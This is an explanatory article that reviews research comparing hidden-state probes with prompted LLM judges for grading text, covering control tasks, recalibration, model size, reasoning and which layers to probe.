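A probe with thousands of weights might also memorise its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so that "table" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

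| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have reached almost the same accuracy by memorising. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the hidden states, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a high score on random tags may not come from the probe alone, because the hidden states may contain the information needed to predict those tags.

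Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A tag memorised for a word in the training data can be useful again when that word appears in the test data, but a customer message usually appears only once. The company can still shuffle its message labels to check for leaks, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did.

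Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out surface cues, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. This doesn't follow if long messages are more often urgent, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and the label. A probe that uses only length would easily beat the same probe trained on shuffled labels.

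The company can fix this by grouping messages of similar length and shuffling the labels within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that long messages tend to be urgent, but little else about urgency. If it reaches an AUC of 0.70 and a probe trained on the original labels reaches 0.85, the difference of 0.15 comes from something other than length.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared its probes with shuffled-label controls. The probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have made its predictions from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position, and the real probes still beat the controls by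 an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another.

Belinkov also describes studies that train the same probe on the hidden states of a model with random weights. Even these hidden states contain a good deal of information about the input, so only the probe's improvement over this baseline reflects what the model learned in training.

### Giving the judge the same labels

The simplest way to use labels with a judge is to recalibrate its output. For a yes-or-no question, a logistic regression on the labels finds two numbers, a and b, that adjust d, the logit of "yes" minus that of "no":

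P(urgent) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·d + b))

Suppose a judge says "yes" too readily, and the regression gives a = 0.8 and b = −2.2. Recalibration then lowers the yes-probability of a message with d = 1 from 0.73 to 0.20. A cut-off of 0.5 on the recalibrated probability corresponds to an original yes-probability of 0.94.

Maia Polo and colleagues extend this idea to grades by fitting a separate cut-off between each grade and the next. They tested six judges on graded chatbot answers and on pairs of answers, using 20 to 320 human labels. On average, the recalibrated probabilities were better calibrated and predicted the human labels more accurately than the raw ones.

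As long as *a* is positive, this method can't change the order of the messages. It could fix the kind of error Llama made on environmental text, but it wouldn't change the AUC on social and governance text. The same limit applies to the quantile matching in *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), which gives a judge's scores the same distribution as human scores. For instance, if people rate 10% of messages a 5, the judge's top 10% become 5s.

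A regression can improve the ranking only if it gets more information than one score per text. Maia Polo and colleagues added features such as length, because all six judges rated long answers lower than people did, other things being equal. These features helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came from recalibration alone. Another option is to grade each text on several attributes and weight the grades, as Cao and colleagues did.

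Examples in the prompt can change the ranking because they affect how the model processes each new message. Their benefit varies widely. They helped GPT-4o-mini little, but greatly helped a small Qwen model score fear of immigration in the study by Licht and colleagues.

Sometimes examples in the prompt mostly change how readily a model answers "yes". *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) asked three models to recognise expressions such as "take a walk", in which the verb adds little meaning. Without examples, a common failure was to answer "no" every time. With examples, two models reached about 84 to 86% accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B said "yes" too often.

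Software can also use labels to choose the examples or rewrite the prompt. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), having software add labelled examples raised a judge's agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86, but the test set had only ten items. Ke and colleagues improved accuracy this way too, although part of their gain came from using several model annotators. Tuning can overfit, as it did for DeepSeek in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*.

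The claim that judges gain little from labels therefore holds only in some setups. None of these studies trained a probe on the same labels, so they can't show which method uses labels better. Mukherjee and Sitaram did train both on the same labels, and the fine-tuned judge beat the probe on two of three benchmarks.

### A fair experiment

A fair experiment would give every method the same labelled messages and count all the labels used, including those for choosing a prompt, a layer or a cut-off. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) makes the same point about panels, where each extra judge uses up labels for fitting and validation.

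Every method should also get the same amount of tuning. Hazenoot and colleagues tried between two and nine prompts per model and concept for the hidden-state methods, but asked all four models the same yes-or-no question about each concept. A better question might have narrowed the gap.

The experiment would compare a probe with the same model's recalibrated yes-probability, the same model with an optimised prompt and examples, an embedding classifier and a word-count classifier. The labels should be graded. The test messages should include some whose length or wording suggests the wrong answer, and should come from several sources. *PoolBench* (2026) requires each concept to span at least three subject areas, so that the vocabulary of one area can't stand in for the concept.

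If the recalibrated judge matched the probe, the labels would mainly have corrected the cut-off, and the company could keep its judge. If embeddings or word counts matched the probe, the company would need the labels but not the judge's hidden states. The probe would have to beat all three, including on the misleading messages, to show that the hidden states add something the company can't get more simply.

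## Whether larger models and reasoning judges close the gap

Many of the results that favour probes come from models that are small by current standards, and from judges that graded without reasoning first. Supporters of probes expect small models to gain the most from probing, because their hidden states contain more information about a text than their written grades show. Supporters of prompting expect this gain to shrink as models improve, because a strong model that reasons before grading can write down nearly everything a probe could find. Both may be right, in which case a probe would make a small, inexpensive model usable but would not improve on the best prompted judges.

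### Probes on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for small models. In the study, Llama-3-8B answered questions from GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths) and GPQA (graduate-level science). DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on logicality, factuality, informativeness, fluency and semantic consistency (faithfulness to the facts in the question).

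The researchers tried to predict DeepSeek's grades with four small models, both by prompting them and by training classifiers on their hidden states. They also merged the grades into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3). The table shows F1 scores in percent, averaged over the 15 combinations of aspect and dataset.

| Model | Five grades, prompted | Five grades, probe | High or low, prompted | High or low, probe |
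|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18 | 52 | 52 | 78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 49 | 46 | 78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 53 | 52 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 51 | 58 | 78 |

Guessing among five equally common grades would score about 20, so the prompted models were close to chance at that task. Li and colleagues report roughly 50 to 60% for their probes on five grades and 80 to 90% on high or low, slightly above these averages. They recommend the probes for coarse filtering, not as a substitute for DeepSeek's exact grades.

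The researchers tested this use by selecting training data. Probes on Qwen3-1.7B labelled each answer high or low on each of the five aspects, and the researchers ranked the answers by their number of "high" labels. They then trained Llama-2-7B on the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on. These models did about as well as models trained on DeepSeek's selection, and both selections mostly beat a random one. This result is valuable because it doesn't depend on matching DeepSeek's grades. But the researchers didn't try a selection based on the small model's written grades, so the test doesn't show that the probe was necessary.

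### How far the small-model results can be trusted

The target grades came from DeepSeek, so the results don't show that people would agree with the probes. The probes were also trained on labels that the prompted models didn't have, and the study has no working baseline to separate the effect of the labels from that of the hidden states. Li and colleagues trained a text classifier, RoBERTa, on the same labels, but when sorting answers into high and low it scored between 43.6 and 46.9 in every test, which is what it would have scored by calling every answer "low". Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B worked little better, averaging 50.

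The researchers balanced the data by keeping equal numbers of answers with each grade, usually fewer than 100. This stops a scorer from doing well by always giving the most common grade, but it makes the results a poor guide to everyday use. Before balancing, DeepSeek had rated 86% of the GSM8K answers high for semantic consistency. If a probe correctly classified 80% of the high answers and 80% of the low ones in that original set, only 39% of the answers it called low would be low. A company using a probe to find urgent messages would get false alarms for the same reason if few of its messages were urgent.

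Balancing also left only 17 to 142 answers in each test set. With 34 answers and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Li and colleagues report the best of many combinations of layer, pooling method and classifier type. If the test answers influenced the choice, the best of ten equally good, independent probes would score about 11 points too high on average. An error of this size could easily change the order of the four models, but it is unlikely to explain average gains of 20 to 36 points over prompting.

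The probes depended heavily on their training data. Probes trained on one maths dataset and tested on the other scored between 24 and 63 on high or low labels. Six of the ten results were no better than labelling every answer "low".

### Is evaluating easier than generating?

Li and colleagues explain their results with the "Semantic Capacity Asymmetry Hypothesis", the idea that evaluating a text accurately takes much less capacity than generating one. A model too small to write good answers may therefore still contain what is needed to evaluate them. Probes on models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters scored nearly the same, which fits this idea.

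However, the experiment compares two ways of evaluating with the same model, so it shows that small models are bad at writing grades, not that evaluating is easier than solving the problem. A direct test would use questions that a model consistently gets wrong and check whether a probe on that model can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones written in the same style.

The capacity a scorer needs probably also depends on what it evaluates. The probes scored 89 for fluency on high or low labels but only 75 for logicality, averaged over all models and datasets. A model can often detect clumsy writing from the words alone, but it has to follow a calculation to find a mistake in it.

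### What changes with size

Prompted judges improve clearly with size within a model family. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. These models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent, without and with reasoning.

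| Model | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64 → 83 | 45 → 47 | 48 → 48 | 52 → 70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86 → 93 | 47 → 60 | 72 → 72 | 66 → 87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95 → 96 | 60 → 79 | 84 → 88 | 77 → 96 |

Probes seem to depend less on model size than prompted judges do. Li and colleagues found that, on high or low labels, the larger model's probe was 3 points better in the Qwen family and no better in the Llama family. Hazenoot and colleagues also found that accuracy varied far less between their probes than between the four models' own answers.

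Models that judge better when prompted still tend to yield better probes. Among the 50 judges studied by Mukherjee and Sitaram, probes raised the accuracy of the weakest quarter from 0.50 to 0.65 and narrowed the gap between the weakest and strongest quarters from 0.17 to 0.08. These quarters reflect the quality of the judges' verdicts, which isn't the same as model size.

Internal scores also kept an advantage at 70 billion parameters. Lai and colleagues found that combining all layers still helped Llama-3.3-70B, though only a little over half as much as it helped models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Maiya and colleagues found that probes on small models beat much larger prompted models. The evidence so far therefore suggests that the gap narrows with size, mainly because prompted judges improve.

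### Where reasoning helps a judge

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and needed 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven labelled examples in the prompt instead of using reasoning raised accuracy by 4.5 points and needed about 8 times as much computation. Reasoning also raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, from 83% to 91%.

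Most of the improvement came from hard chat comparisons and from maths and code. On safety, a detailed rubric without reasoning reached 95%, compared with 88% for reasoning without the rubric. The rubric stated what counts as a proper refusal, which longer reasoning can't supply. Similarly, a company with its own definition of urgency should write it down before paying for reasoning.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found much the same pattern with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most with maths and coding, but it helped little with safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made those judgments worse. In the failures they examined, the judge had brought in considerations irrelevant to the comparison. The possible benefit of choosing between judging with and without reasoning shrank as the models grew.

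In maths and coding, the right verdict usually depends on which answer is correct. These gains therefore show that reasoning helps a judge check facts and steps, but they are weaker evidence that it helps a judge score concepts on which people's impressions differ.

Results for stronger models are mixed too. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) compared judges' labels with human labels of what software agents were doing on a computer. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol reached an F1 of 97.0 at identifying the subgoal an agent was pursuing, close to the human 98.4. But some models did better with no reasoning than with a little. More reasoning also generally made the judges worse at deciding whether a subgoal was feasible, because they became too optimistic.

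More reasoning may also fail to improve a judge. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference on 84% of pass-or-fail decisions at both its default and high reasoning settings, although it wrote about four times as many reasoning tokens at the high one. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, had more room to improve, and its agreement rose from 72% at its lowest setting to 84% at its highest.

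*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) examined more subjective verdicts, comparing five frontier models with and without reasoning. Reasoning hardly changed how much the models agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 and 0.79). On 21 disputed scenarios, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study did not measure whether reasoning brought the models' judgments closer to people's.

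*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured consistency instead. On hard pairs, many weaker judges became much less consistent when they could not write a rationale, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. These studies give a company with a strong judge little reason to expect long reasoning to improve its urgency grades, although none of them tested urgency. The company could test this on a small labelled sample of its own messages.

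### Whether the verdict is there before the reasoning

If the hidden state before the reasoning already determined the grade, a company could read the grade with a probe and skip the reasoning. The clearest evidence that hidden states can determine an output this early comes from question answering. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), linear probes predicted a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states could change the answer, so the two were not just correlated.

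*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained attention probes on DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stopping the reasoning once a probe was 95% confident cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the model's performance. The probe was confident from the first step on some questions, but on others its confidence grew as the model wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that the model was using that reasoning to reach its answer.

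The evidence on judges is limited. Mukherjee and Sitaram list a "CoT pre-commit" fraction of about 0.80, which appears to mean that roughly 80% of verdicts were settled before the written reasoning. Even if that reading is right, a probe that perfectly predicted the judge's verdicts before the reasoning was written would still disagree with the human grade wherever the judge did.

Output probabilities are no substitute, because a written explanation tends to concentrate them on one grade. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found the same problem with verdicts, where the verdict token only repeats the choice the judge already made in its explanation.

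### Judging through compressed steps

A judge can also take intermediate steps without writing them out. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, built such a judge, LatentGRM, from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Instead of picking one token at each step, LatentGRM keeps the ten most probable ones and uses a weighted average of their input vectors as its next input:

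z = Σ p(v) · E(v)

Here E(v) is the input vector of token v, and p(v) is its probability, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. If "met" had a weight of 0.6 and "unmet" 0.4, the next input would mix their vectors in that proportion. The judge also adds random noise to the weights, so that repeated runs differ and it can take a majority vote across them.

LatentGRM was trained on 35,612 comparisons with written evaluations against a rubric. An encoder compressed every eight or so tokens of each evaluation into one step, and the judge learned to produce those steps and the final preference by itself. LatentGRM needed 64 to 79 steps, while a comparable judge wrote roughly 580 to 720 tokens. With five runs per comparison, LatentGRM was six to seven times faster on the same hardware.

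Accuracy did not suffer. Over eight benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 69.0%, compared with 68.1% for a judge trained on the same data to write its evaluations. On four of the benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues also tested a judge trained to give only a verdict. These are the averages:

| Judge (8 billion parameters) | One run | Majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 69.8% | 71.8% |
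| Written evaluation | 67.4% | 72.1% |
| Latent steps | 70.4% | 73.5% |

The judge that gave only a verdict, with no intermediate steps, came within 2 points of LatentGRM and beat a single written evaluation. Most of the accuracy on these benchmarks therefore came from training rather than from written or latent reasoning. The exception was the hard chat comparisons, where, with five runs, the verdict-only judge reached 67%, the judge that wrote evaluations reached 71% and LatentGRM reached 73%.

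The reasoning steps do affect the judge's preference. The researchers took 398 pairs and changed one criterion in the rubric so that it favoured a particular answer, for example by asking for detail instead of brevity. They then fed the steps produced under the new rubric into a run that still had the old one. Early steps had little effect, but the full sequence moved the preference towards the favoured answer by 2.75 in log-odds, enough to raise that answer's probability from 50% to 94%. A probe that read this judge's hidden state before the first step could miss part of the later steps' effect.

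People can't read LatentGRM's hidden reasoning steps to check them, so Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to turn the steps back into text. That model almost perfectly recovered which criteria were met (an F1 of 98.9%). But they tested it on steps compressed from existing written evaluations, so the score doesn't measure how faithfully the text would explain verdicts that LatentGRM reaches by itself.

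### Very few probes on the largest models

Hardly any study has trained a scoring probe on a model of frontier size. Mukherjee and Sitaram include five judges with 70 billion to 405 billion parameters, but only to check the effect of scale, and leave them out of the main panel of 50. The largest model in the comparison by Maiya and colleagues has 123 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues stop at 8 billion. *Reasoning Theater* and the work by Kramár and colleagues on Gemini do probe very large models, but the first does so to predict answers and the second to detect misuse, not to grade texts.

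None of these studies compares the written grades of a current frontier model with a probe on that same model, using human grades as the reference. One reason is that outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed models. Strong judges already come close to human graders on some tasks, which leaves a probe less room to improve. On tasks where they don't, such as scoring subjective concepts, nobody has shown whether a probe on the judge's hidden states would match human grades more closely.

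## Which concepts and kinds of writing favour each method

A probe on a medium-sized open model can beat a much stronger judge on one kind of writing and lose to it on another. The broadest comparison is *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark from an ICML 2026 workshop. Its 95 settings cover creative writing, summaries, safety, ten languages and 33 writing genres. The researchers trained probes on Qwen3-32B with labelled examples and compared them with reward models and GPT-5.4 as a prompted judge.

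A reward model is a language model that developers train on people's choices between answers, so that it can give any answer a single score. Developers then use these scores to train chatbots to write answers that people prefer.

The table shows how often each method picked the better of two texts.

| Texts | Probes | Other scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 95 settings | 78.1% | 70.1% (best reward model or untuned GPT-5.4) |
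| Creative writing labelled by experts | 96% | 11–15% (reward models) |
| Specialised texts, such as academic reviews and advertising copy | 85% | 57% |
| Two datasets on which annotators disagree | at most 57% | at most 57% |

The probes had the highest mean but won only 43 of the 95 settings. This can happen because the mean depends on the size of each win and loss. If the probes led by 20 points in 43 settings and trailed by 2 points in the other 52, their average lead would be about 8 points. A few extreme results could have a similar effect. The probes were also compared with several other methods, and lost a setting whenever any one of them did better. A company that scores only one kind of text therefore can't rely on the mean to choose a method.

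The probes led partly because they were trained on labels, which the untuned judge did not have. The researchers tuned GPT-5.4's prompt with DSPy, a program that improves prompts automatically. This narrowed the gap on some tasks, but the tuned judge's verdicts still depended on the order of the texts, and it still trailed the probes on the hardest creative and specialised texts.

### When a scorer prefers the worse text

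On the creative writing labelled by experts, the reward models usually gave the worse text a higher score for all 14 dimensions of quality. They were right only 11 to 15% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so their scores contain useful information but point in the wrong direction. Reversing their choices would give an accuracy of 85 to 89%, and a few labelled pairs would be enough to show that they need reversing. The probes' lead would then be 7 to 11 points instead of more than 80.

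Such a uniform reversal suggests that one feature separates the better texts from the worse ones on every dimension. It could be a plainer style, or whether a human or a model wrote the text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are biased towards the styles of particular language models. If the worse texts came from such models, a probe could score well by learning to recognise the author.

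Reward models can do well on fiction if developers train them on it. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected LitBench, a set of story pairs from Reddit, with 43,827 for training and 2,480 for testing. The best prompted judge they tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people's preferences 73% of the time. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a reward model trained on writing preferences, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for the best reward models that only output a score. These results fit *JudgeBreak*'s explanation that reward models learn a narrow idea of quality from their training data and do worse on texts far from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so newer judges may do as well as the reward models.

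Reward models help train chatbots, so a prompted judge might pick up the reward models' preferences. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 judges explicit criteria for choosing between two answers. The criteria helped, but the judges remained less accurate when a criterion favoured the answer that most people liked less. The researchers think that the judges had learned the majority's preferences in training, and that these preferences interfered with following the instructions.

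*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that training had a much weaker effect on models' preferences. The study used seven checkpoints, saved at different stages of training, from two families of 7-billion-parameter models. The models wrote 1,389 very short stories and judged which of two stories was more creative or better. Later training made the models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories. A reward model's reversed preferences are therefore a reason to test a prompted judge for the same fault, but not to assume that the judge has it.

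The company could have this problem if it scored its support staff's replies and wanted them short and blunt. It should test the judge on pairs in which the worse reply is longer and friendlier, because general chatbot training may bias the judge towards that reply.

### How disagreement between raters limits accuracy

No method in *JudgeBreak* exceeded 57% accuracy on PRISM, a collection of preferences from people of different cultures, or on judgements of creativity in Chatbot Arena. *JudgeBreak* attributes this to disagreement among the annotators. If 57% of people prefer one text and 43% the other, and the label comes from one randomly chosen person, even a scorer that always picks the more popular text will match the label only 57% of the time.

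The company can estimate this ceiling by having two people label the same pairs. If they agree on a share *a* of the pairs, the best possible accuracy against a single rater lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

On HH-RLHF, annotators agree on about 63% of the pairs, which would put the ceiling on accuracy between 63% and 75%. The ceiling is 63% if people agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 75% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. The best method that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested on that dataset reached only 58%, so disagreement doesn't explain all of the difficulty there. A low score for every method therefore isn't enough to show that the labels are the problem.

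One remedy is to train the raters and keep only the clear cases. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) did this for WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply a rubric, then graded each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair was kept only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This makes the labels more consistent but removes the close calls, so accuracy on such a dataset overstates how well a scorer would do on ordinary pairs.

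Another remedy is to score each group's view separately. Suppose the company's technical staff consider login problems most urgent, while its sales staff consider threats to cancel most urgent. A probe trained on both teams' labels would learn a compromise that suits neither. The company could instead train one probe per team, or write one prompt per team if each can explain its view.

### Concepts that are hard to put into a prompt

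Some concepts are easier to show with examples than to describe. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) tried to identify the party of members of the US Congress from single tweets, using a set of 190,491. When prompted, Llama-3.1-8B named the right party 64.4% of the time. A probe on the model's hidden states reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.935.

AUC and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but a follow-up study, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), gives the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores for each party, which allow a rough conversion. If the scores are normally distributed and the parties are equally common, the best cut-off would classify about 84% of the tweets correctly. The choice of measure therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap of about 20 points.

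The labels record the author's party, which a reader may not be able to tell from the tweet. Senator Rand Paul, for instance, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December. A probe can learn from the labels that such habits go with one party, but nobody could list them all in a prompt. If tweets by the same politician were in both the training and the test data, the probe could also have learned to recognise individuals. The judge was also a small model. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of research with language models, GPT-4 has classified political tweets better than experts and crowdworkers did, without being given any examples.

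Prompting works well when a political slant is visible in the text. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o rate model-written essays on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. On a sample of the essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten people's ratings (intraclass correlation of 0.91).

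In the same study, probes were trained to predict how liberal or conservative 552 US politicians were, as measured by their voting records. For the best attention head in each of three models, the Spearman correlation was about 0.85. Without retraining, the probes also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.80. But the prompts contained only the name of the politician or outlet, so the correlations show that the models associate names with political positions, not that the probes can grade the slant of an article.

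The left-right position of a party manifesto has a technical definition. Political scientists assign each sentence to a category in a detailed codebook and count the right-wing (R), left-wing (L) and other (O) sentences. The manifesto's score is (R − L) / (R + L + O), so a manifesto with 30 right-wing, 10 left-wing and 60 other sentences scores 0.20. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, trained models on 1,005 manifestos and tested them on 147 later ones. The table shows Spearman correlations with the codebook scores.

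| Method | Left–right scale | Cultural scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned sentence encoder | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 7B, prompted without examples | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The encoder misclassified more than 30% of the right-wing and left-wing sentences, but many of these errors cancelled out over a whole manifesto. The comparison shows how much labels can help when the concept depends on a codebook. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), citing earlier work, describes a likely reason labels help, which is that a model may score the concept it learned in training when the researchers' definition is different. The comparison doesn't test hidden states as such, because it used an encoder fine-tuned on more than a million sentences. It also used a small judge and didn't tune the judge's prompt.

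Scoring sentiment doesn't require a codebook, and the probes' advantage depends mostly on the model. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) found that probes on Llama models detected sentiment up to 14% more accurately than prompting did. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), a probe on Qwen3-0.6B classified emotions 21 percentage points more accurately than the same model did when prompted, but the gap was smaller for larger models. The researchers had filtered the data using a Qwen model's labels, which may have inflated the prompted Qwen models' accuracy.

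Even with small models, the output probabilities may contain most of what a user needs. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, in two Qwen2.5 models. A probe given only a text's scores along these directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 89 to 91% accuracy. The researchers then trained classifiers on film reviews or tweets to correct the models' own answers, and tested them on 20,000 Amazon reviews. Adding the emotion scores did not consistently improve a classifier that otherwise used only the difference between the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative". The scores might help more if the classifiers were trained on labelled product reviews.

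Urgency can be more like sentiment or more like the concepts in the manifesto codebook. If the company means the harm a customer will suffer by waiting, it can explain this in one sentence, and a good judge should do well. If its staff also rely on dozens of product-specific signs, such as an error message that always precedes an outage, a scorer may learn more from labels than from a prompt.

### Persuasion and personality

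Some studies of social concepts use another model's labels as the reference, so they can't show which method agrees better with people. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B with about 100 conversations per class, all written by GPT-4o. They compared the probes with two prompted judges, Llama-3.2-3B itself and GPT-4.1-nano, and the results differed across the three things they measured.

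The first was whether one speaker persuaded the other. Conversations between people about donating to charity were labelled by whether the person decided to donate. The probe and the prompted Llama model reached nearly the same peak AUC, both around the middle of the conversation, where people usually announced their decision. However, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional unsuccessful conversations to balance the data, so a scorer could score higher by recognising machine-written text. GPT-4 labelled a second dataset, of conversations between models, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 50 conversations (kappa 0.80).

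The second was the persuader's strategy, meaning an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of only 0.33, so Jaipersaud and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano's answers as the reference. At most points in the conversations, the probe's average mix of strategies was closer to this reference than the prompted Llama model's was. This is weak evidence for the probe, because two scorers can both find emotional appeals in half of the conversations and still disagree about every conversation, and the reference may not match people's judgements.

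The third concept was the personality of the person being persuaded, for which the researchers had human data. No method was best overall. The probe did slightly better than the others on extraversion and worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness. A short conversation about a donation probably reveals too little about someone's personality for any method to do well.

Other researchers use hidden states to measure the personality of a language model itself. A persona vector is the difference between the average hidden state when a prompt encourages a trait and the average when a prompt discourages it. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use this vector to place the model's neutral behaviour between the two extremes:

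Score = s_neg + c · (s_pos − s_neg)

A prompted judge scores answers from 0 to 100, giving an average of s_pos for answers that show the trait and s_neg for answers that avoid it. The neutral hidden state's position along the persona vector is c. If s_pos is 90, s_neg is 10 and c is 0.3, the score is 10 + 0.3 × (90 − 10) = 34. Ma and colleagues found that rewording the questions changed these scores less than it changed questionnaire results. But the scale still comes from a judge, so an error in either average would carry over into the score.

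Judges seem good at recognising traits that a text expresses openly. In *PERSONA* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of personality traits in 200 answers had an average correlation of 0.91 with three experts' ratings. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of texts for how "evil" they were. One agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 28 pairs and the other on 29. The judge had scored one text in each pair below 20 and the other above 70, so this result supports using a judge to separate extremes, but not to grade the cases in between.

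Hidden states also reflect how people think traits relate to one another. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) derived directions for 220 traits and compared the similarities between those directions with trait similarities from human data. The correlation was 0.64 when the prompts named only the trait and 0.78 when they also named characters. These results suggest that persona directions are meaningful, but the study didn't use them to score texts and compare the scores with human ratings.

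### The best layer depends on the model

In *JudgeBreak*, choosing the layer by cross-validation raised the probes' accuracy by 8 points on average. The finding held for six models from four families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. However, the layers chosen for one architecture did not work well for another.

Sadeghi and Becker, by contrast, found that a layer fixed in advance did almost as well as the best one. Tam's results show how both findings can be true. The probe's AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five of Llama's 32 layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14, and stayed between 0.92 and 0.945 through the last layer. Avoiding the early layers therefore matters a great deal, but the choice among the later ones matters very little. In Kim and colleagues' three models, the best attention heads were in layers 15, 16 and 24, but many heads between layers 10 and 20 did nearly as well.

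The last layers may be a poor choice for other concepts, as they were in Lai and colleagues' tests. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* found that middle layers worked best for telling positive from negative texts. A company that changes its model or concept should therefore choose the layer again.

Choosing the best layer for a linear probe requires enough labelled texts. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports that the best layer for detecting empathy varied between 8 and 16 across models. But its test set was so small that random directions had an average AUC of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the layer that scored best may have done so by chance.

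The method used to find the direction can matter even more than the layer. At layer 18, Tam used the difference between the average Republican and Democratic hidden states and got an AUC of only 0.715, far below the trained probe's. Hazenoot and colleagues also found that concept vectors did worse than linear probes on all three of their topics. They suggest that a concept vector works only if the concept is prominent in the model, while a probe needs only a boundary that separates the labelled examples.

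## Whether a scorer carries over to text unlike its training data

Suppose the software company has trained an urgency probe on customer emails and then opens a live chat. A prompted judge can score the chat messages with the same prompt, because the definition of urgency hasn't changed. The probe learned its weights from emails, and those weights may depend on greetings, length or other features that chat messages lack, so sceptics expect it to fail on new kinds of text. Defenders reply that the weights capture a direction that the model uses to represent urgency in any text.

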